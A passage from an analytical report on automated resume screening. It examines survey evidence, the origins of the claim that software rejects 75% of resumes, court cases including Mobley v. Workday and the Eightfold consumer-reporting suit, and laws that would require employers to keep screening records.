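Bommasani and colleagues counted "do not recommend" as a rejection, but they couldn't see what the employers did next. They cite research on smaller applicant pools in which employers shortlisted 18% to 31% of the people whom software had ranked in the bottom half. Researchers would have to ask employers or examine their records to learn how often the software's recommendation decides the outcome.

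The most cited survey appears in *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021), from Harvard Business School and the consulting firm Accenture. The survey covered 2,275 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany, all at companies with at least 50 employees. It took place in January and February 2020, so it is now mainly useful as history.

About 63% of the companies surveyed, and 75% of those in the United States, had a recruiting management system, which can score applicants automatically. The report says that over 90% of employers used this system to filter or rank applicants, which can only mean over 90% of the companies that had one, or just under 60% of all those surveyed. Bommasani and colleagues cite the report for the claim that over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants, but the report doesn't support that claim.

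"Filter or rank" also covers very different practices. Some companies may have rejected everyone below a cutoff, while others may have had a recruiter read the whole ranked list.

Almost half of the companies in the survey screened out applicants with an employment gap of more than six months, whatever the reason. A parser that drops a job or misreads a date can create such a gap, and the filter would then reject the applicant before a recruiter could notice the mistake.

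In a survey question about highly skilled jobs, 88% of executives said that their process excluded qualified people who didn't match the job description exactly. This figure doesn't measure how many qualified people each company lost.

For *Recruitment rewired* (March 2026), Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spoke to over 30 employers about their use of automation. It concluded that many were probably making decisions without meaningful human involvement. Most of the employers believed that their tools only supported human decisions, according to DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026). National Technology News' *ICO warns businesses over use of automated hiring tools* reports that automation was most common in the early filtering of candidates.

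The employers had volunteered to talk, so the findings don't support a national percentage. They do suggest a weakness in surveys such as *Hidden Workers*, because an executive may sincerely but wrongly report that people make the decisions.

BetaNews' *Study debunks viral claim that AI filters out most job applicants* reports that 92% of recruiters interviewed by Enhancv, a company that sells a resume builder, said their systems don't automatically reject resumes for formatting or content. Enhancv interviewed 25 US recruiters, according to *Study reveals ATS rarely auto-rejects CVs, debunks 75% myth* (Williams, 2025), so 23 gave that answer. Even if the sample were random, the true share could be anywhere from about 74% to 99%. The figure also leaves out rejections based on knockout questions.

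Some popular figures don't measure current use. Jobgether's *AI Rejected Your Application. Here's Why No One Says So* argues that software usually decides who gets rejected, citing a survey of nearly a thousand business leaders that projected 83% of companies would screen resumes with AI by the end of 2025. Even if that projection was right, a company that screens resumes with AI may still have people make the rejections. Figures showing that nearly all Fortune 500 companies have an applicant tracking system are less relevant, since a company can use one simply to store applications.

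### The claim that software rejects 75% of resumes

Career websites often state that software rejects 75% of resumes before anyone reads them. The claim seems to come from Preptel, a company that sold job seekers help with getting past applicant tracking systems. CIO's *Five insider secrets for beating applicant tracking systems* (about 2012) attributes the figure to Preptel but gives no sample or method.

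Preptel also gave inconsistent odds. In a press release reproduced in RecruitingDaily's *How to Beat the Automated Resume Screening System and Get Hired* (2012), its founder put the average applicant's chance of a "hit" from a computer at 4 to 5 percent, which would mean about 95% fail.

Later articles made the figure sound better established. Fortune's *How to keep your resume from getting lost in cyberspace* (2014) said it probably came from a Preptel study. HiringThing's *Applicant Tracking Systems Aren’t Excluding Job Applicants—People Are* reports that by 2019 a CNBC headline said 75% of resumes are never read by a human. CIO had written that the systems "kill 75 percent of candidates' chances of landing an interview", which could also describe resumes that a recruiter sees far down a list.

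Assaf (2020), in *your job application was rejected by a human, not a computer*, traced the figure's citations from one website to the next and found no study, and no published study appears to support it. Preptel went out of business in 2013.

Ashby's and SAP's software can reject applicants automatically, and Tennessee's hiring process does. Assaf therefore overstates the human role by concluding that these systems only rank applicants and that a person always makes the rejection. The share of rejections that are automatic probably varies widely between employers.

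The CIO article also describes a test in which the research firm Bersin & Associates wrote an ideal resume for a clinical scientist position and submitted it to a system made by Taleo. The software missed one job because the date came before the employer's name, and it also missed several degrees. It rated the resume only 43% relevant. One resume can't establish a rejection rate, but the test shows how reading errors can lower a well-qualified applicant's ranking.

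A high rejection rate at the resume stage can occur without automatic rejection. Li, Raymond and Bergman compared algorithms with the recruiters at a company that had rejected about 95% of applicants at that stage. An applicant who gets a standard rejection email can't tell whether a recruiter read the resume. If the employer's applicant tracking system records when someone opens a file, the employer could check by counting the rejected applications that nobody had opened.

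## Court cases and documented failures

A court case covers far fewer applicants than an audit or survey, but it can reveal software settings, internal documents and testimony that researchers never see. It may establish that a failure happened or how an employer configured its software. It can't show how common such failures are, because most rejected applicants don't know what software the employer used and so have little reason to sue. Experts say this is one reason there have been so few lawsuits, according to Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

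Much of what the press reports about these lawsuits is also unproven. A complaint contains allegations, and if the defendant moves to dismiss it, the judge assumes that the factual allegations are true and decides whether the alleged conduct would break the law. Bussing calls such a motion a legal "So what?" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. A judge or jury makes findings only after weighing the evidence, and most cases settle before then.

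### An age limit written into the software

One of the clearest cases didn't require AI. iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. AARP's *tracking legal trends in age discrimination in employment* recounts that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) sued the company in 2022 for programming its software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older.

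The EEOC alleged that the software had turned away more than 200 qualified applicants. One woman was rejected when she applied with her real date of birth, then offered an interview when she reapplied with a later date and otherwise identical details. This was a paired-resume test with a single pair, which would prove little about a language model, because its answers can vary, but is much stronger evidence of a fixed rule.

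iTutorGroup agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 and denied wrongdoing, so no court ruled on the allegations. The step at fault was filtering. Applicants had typed their dates of birth into a form, and better OCR or parsing would have made no difference.

### Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool

Amazon's hiring software failed at ranking applicants. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had begun building the software in 2014 to rate applicants from one to five stars, and had trained it on ten years of resumes, most of them from men. It marked down resumes containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers corrected its treatment of those terms but couldn't be sure it wouldn't discriminate in other ways, and Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017.

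The software presumably read the word "women's" correctly, so the problem was the weight it gave the word. In Cowgill's mathematical model, an algorithm trained on consistent past choices copies their bias, which is a possible explanation.

Reuters relied on unnamed people who knew the project. They said recruiters had looked at the software's recommendations but never relied on them alone, while Amazon said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The report is good evidence that a resume-ranking model can learn a bias against women, but it doesn't show that the bias kept anyone from being hired. The tool is also much older than today's language models.

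### Mobley v. Workday

The most important current case is against Workday, whose software many large employers use to manage job applications. Derek Mobley sued the company in February 2023, alleging that its screening tools disproportionately disqualified applicants who were Black, disabled or over 40 (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Biased Against Black, Older Applicants, Suit Says*, 2023).

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint but let Mobley amend it. She summarised the new allegations in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024). Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday since 2017, and every employer rejected him. One of the jobs had much the same requirements as work he was already doing for that company as a contractor.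 His resume listed his degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and his graduation year of 1995, which could have revealed his race and approximate age.

Mobley applied for another job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. The timing suggests that software sent the rejection, but it doesn't show which software made the decision. A wrong answer to a knockout question could have triggered the same email then, without any AI.

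#### How much 100 rejections prove

Lin considered the 100 rejections enough, together with the other allegations, for the case to proceed. As statistical evidence they are harder to interpret. The plaintiffs say that applicants submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million job offers, as BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports. That is about one offer for every 13 applications. If each application had this chance and the results were independent, the probability of 100 failures would be:

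(1 − 27/356)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.04%

But the result depends heavily on the assumed success rate. For someone applying to very competitive jobs, with a 2% chance each time, the probability of 100 rejections in a row is about 13% (0.98¹⁰⁰). And with hundreds of millions of applications a year, some people will have long runs of rejections even if the software is fair. To show bias, the plaintiffs need to compare the results of large groups of applicants.

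#### Whether a vendor can be liable

US discrimination law mainly covers employers, and Workday argued that it only sells software. Mobley's lawyers argued that the law should still apply because Workday was an employment agency, an agent of the employers, or an indirect employer.

Lin rejected the first because an employment agency finds workers for employers, while Mobley had found the jobs himself. She accepted the second because the federal laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers let its software do part of their traditional job of rejecting or advancing applicants. She therefore didn't need to decide the third.

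She distinguished this from an employer's use of a spreadsheet to sort workers by date of birth and exclude everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker wouldn't be liable, because its program plays no part in choosing whom to hire. By this reasoning, a vendor probably isn't liable if its software only applies an employer's own knockout questions, but it may be if its model scores resumes.

At the hearing, Lin had asked about a hypothetical vendor that secretly programs its tool to exclude graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the exclusion to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that if the vendor could not be held liable as an agent, apparently nobody would be.

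Judge Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims because Mobley hadn't alleged facts showing that Workday intended to discriminate. The main remaining claim was disparate impact, which means that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whatever the intent. The plaintiffs must show a significant disparity and identify the practice that caused it. At that stage, Lin had decided only that their allegations were plausible.

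#### The age-discrimination collective

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which others can join by opting in. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since September 24, 2020, and been "denied employment recommendations".

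According to the order, one of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, uses AI to extract skills from the job posting and from the application or resume, then shows the employer how well they match. The possible results are "strong", "good", "fair", "low", "pending" and "unable to score". Because the result depends on the extracted skills, missing "SQL" on Zoë Brandt's resume could lower her match from "good" to "fair", and the recruiter would see only the lower result. The lawsuit is about whether the tools' recommendations disadvantage certain groups, and none of the plaintiffs' main allegations concerns this kind of extraction error.

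Workday argued that it doesn't recommend anyone and that each employer can switch the AI features on or off. Lin replied that a tool can take part in a decision without making it, so an applicant who received a "low" match might qualify for the collective, but one screened out only by the employer's own criteria would not. She left the parties to work out which results counted as a recommendation.

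Preliminary certification requires little evidence. Its only direct effect is to send possible members a notice inviting them to join. Workday objected that 1.1 billion applications had been rejected through its software during the period and that the notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that the size of the group was no reason to withhold the notice.

She also acknowledged that the tools might have different effects at different employers, but reasoned that the plaintiffs could try to prove a net effect across all of them. That may be difficult, because a combined figure could hide a problem at some employers, just as pooling the pymetrics data hid the positions that failed the four-fifths guideline.

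#### The rulings of 2026

In March 2026 Judge Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age-discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants, as HR Dive reports. In July she refused to let the company appeal that point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

On June 22 she let several more claims proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that California's discrimination law can apply to applicants and jobs in other states, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Workday can also be liable under that law for its own conduct, even if its customers are not.

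She also allowed a disability claim by one plaintiff, Jill Hughes, based on Hughes's asthma and history of cancer, according to HR Dive. Hughes alleges that screening tools can infer illness from medical leave or from patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. The alleged fault is in ranking or filtering, and could occur even if the software read every date correctly. But a parsing error that created a false employment gap could have the same effect.

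Lin dismissed another plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs hadn't followed the correct procedure for adding it. She also dismissed a new theory that Workday's use of the tools to hire its own staff made it liable as an employer. Both decisions were procedural and don't show whether the tools treat Asian applicants fairly.

#### What the plaintiffs have been unable to get

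Workday says that it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups. In May 2026 another judge, Laurel Beeler, ruled that the company doesn't have to give the plaintiffs its bias-testing data. Attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*).

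Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that Workday legally controlled the data. A year earlier, Lin had thought Workday could probably access such data to notify possible members of the collective. Some employers told the plaintiffs to ask Workday instead. Beeler did order Workday to produce the workforce reports it files with the government, but those cover its own workforce, a tiny part of the hiring done with its software.

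This makes it harder to settle the central question of whether the tools have a disparate impact. The test results might support either Workday or the plaintiffs, but outsiders can't check them.

#### Workday's reply and the March 2027 hearing

On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action, which would let a few plaintiffs represent everyone in a similar position without each person having to opt in. The proposed classes allege discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability.

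Workday denies the allegations. It says that its tools consider job qualifications rather than protected traits and that its customers make the hiring decisions. On November 10 it opposed the class action and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its main arguments:

- The three disputed tools came from two companies and learned from different data, and each customer decides whether and how to use them. Besides Candidate Skills Match, they are Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a job, and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters.
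- For the overwhelming majority of the people in the collective, there is no evidence that the AI ever scored them.
- The plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data they obtained doesn't include it, and gave no opinion on whether the tools caused the rejections.
- The plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed tool as from nearly 500 that hadn't.

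The last argument is potentially the strongest, because applicants who weren't scored by AI can serve as a comparison group. But nearly everyone who joins a lawsuit about rejection will have been rejected, whatever software the employer used. A better test would include all applicants and compare the gap in rejection rates between older and younger ones at employers with and without the tool, ideally before and after each employer started using it. That would require the applicant data that the plaintiffs have had trouble getting.

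Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. A ruling for the plaintiffs would mean only that they can sue as a group. As of early December 2026, no court had found that Workday's tools discriminate.

### The consumer-reporting case against Eightfold

In January 2026, two job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold in California. The company's AI scores applicants from 0 to 5 on how well they match a job. They argue that the scores are consumer reports, like credit reports or background checks, and that Eightfold didn't follow the rules for such reports. This argument doesn't require them to prove that the scores are biased.

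The main federal rules come from the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. Before an employer obtains a consumer report on an applicant, it must tell them and get their permission. Before it rejects someone because of the report, it must give them a copy. The applicant can then dispute mistakes, and the company that produced the report must investigate.

The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold gathers information about applicants beyond what they submit, and that low-scoring applicants may be discarded before a person looks at them. Eightfold has denied scraping social media and says it uses data that applicants share or its customers provide. The legal claim is that applicants received no notice and had no chance to correct the report. The case concerns ranking and the human review that should follow it.

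If the plaintiffs win, the case could also reveal a lot about parsing. An applicant who received a copy of the report might notice a missing job or wrong date before the rejection was final. Mira Carpentier could see that the software had turned "Quantim Foods" into "Quantum Foods". It is unclear how much of the extracted record the report would have to include.

### No court case about a misread resume

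No court or regulator appears to have found that an employer rejected someone because a parser misread their resume. The best documented parsing errors come from tests and vendors. For example, Taleo's software missed a job and several degrees on an ideal resume, and German names lost their umlauts in Recruitly's comparison.

A story carried by KVIA, a Texas television station, describes a tool that gave weight to the word "baseball" for a job unrelated to sport. The journalist Hilke Schellmann suggested that the word happened to be common in the resumes the tool analysed. The software had read the word correctly but learned an irrelevant pattern, so the failure was in ranking rather than parsing.

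The lack of cases is weak evidence that misreadings are rare. Applicants normally see a rejection email rather than the parsed record, so they can't tell whether the parser dropped a job from their resume or the recruiter wasn't interested. An applicant whose two-column resume was scrambled may also have no legal claim unless the error affects a protected group more than others or breaks a rule about accuracy.

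### Laws that would produce better evidence

New York City's Local Law 144 requires published bias audits, but several other laws could produce evidence about individual decisions. Of these, Illinois's law and parts of California's rules are already in force, while the main duties in Colorado and the European Union appear to start later.

Since October 2025, California's civil rights regulations have required employers to keep job applications and data from automated decision systems for at least four years. They don't require bias testing, but a court can consider whether an employer tested its system and how well. Separate state privacy rules, due to apply to hiring decisions from January 2027, require covered businesses to give notice before using certain automated systems and to explain on request how a system reached its result.

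Since January 2026, Illinois law has required employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions. It also bans AI use that has a discriminatory effect and the use of postcodes as a stand-in for a protected group. It doesn't require employers to test their tools, so applicants may learn that AI was involved but not how well it performed.

Colorado legislators passed a broad AI law in 2024 and postponed its start from February to June 2026. They appear to have since replaced it with a narrower law that starts in January 2027. Both versions give rejected applicants an explanation, a way to correct wrong personal data and an opportunity for human review. The right to correct data is the most likely of these to uncover parsing errors.

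The European Union's AI Act classifies software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Providers must test and document these systems and design them so that people can oversee them. Employers must tell applicants when they use such a system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. People affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers appear to have postponed them to December 2027.

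Since October 2026, Connecticut's law SB 5 has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). The law makes it harder for employers to blame the software, but doesn't by itself produce any data.

Requiring bias tests helps outsiders only if someone publishes the results or has to hand them over. After Beeler's ruling, Maatman and colleagues advised companies to have lawyers direct their bias tests so that the results stay privileged. California's regulations may instead encourage disclosure, because a company that wants a court to count its testing in its favor will probably have to reveal the results.

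Records are also useful only if they separate the steps of screening. An investigator can't tell from a final score of 62 whether the parser left out a job from the applicant's work history or the model undervalued it. An employer would need to keep the original file, the extracted text and fields, the model's exact version and settings, its score, and a record of whether a person opened the application before rejecting it. With those records, an investigator could correct the parsed fields, run the same model again and see whether the applicant would have passed.
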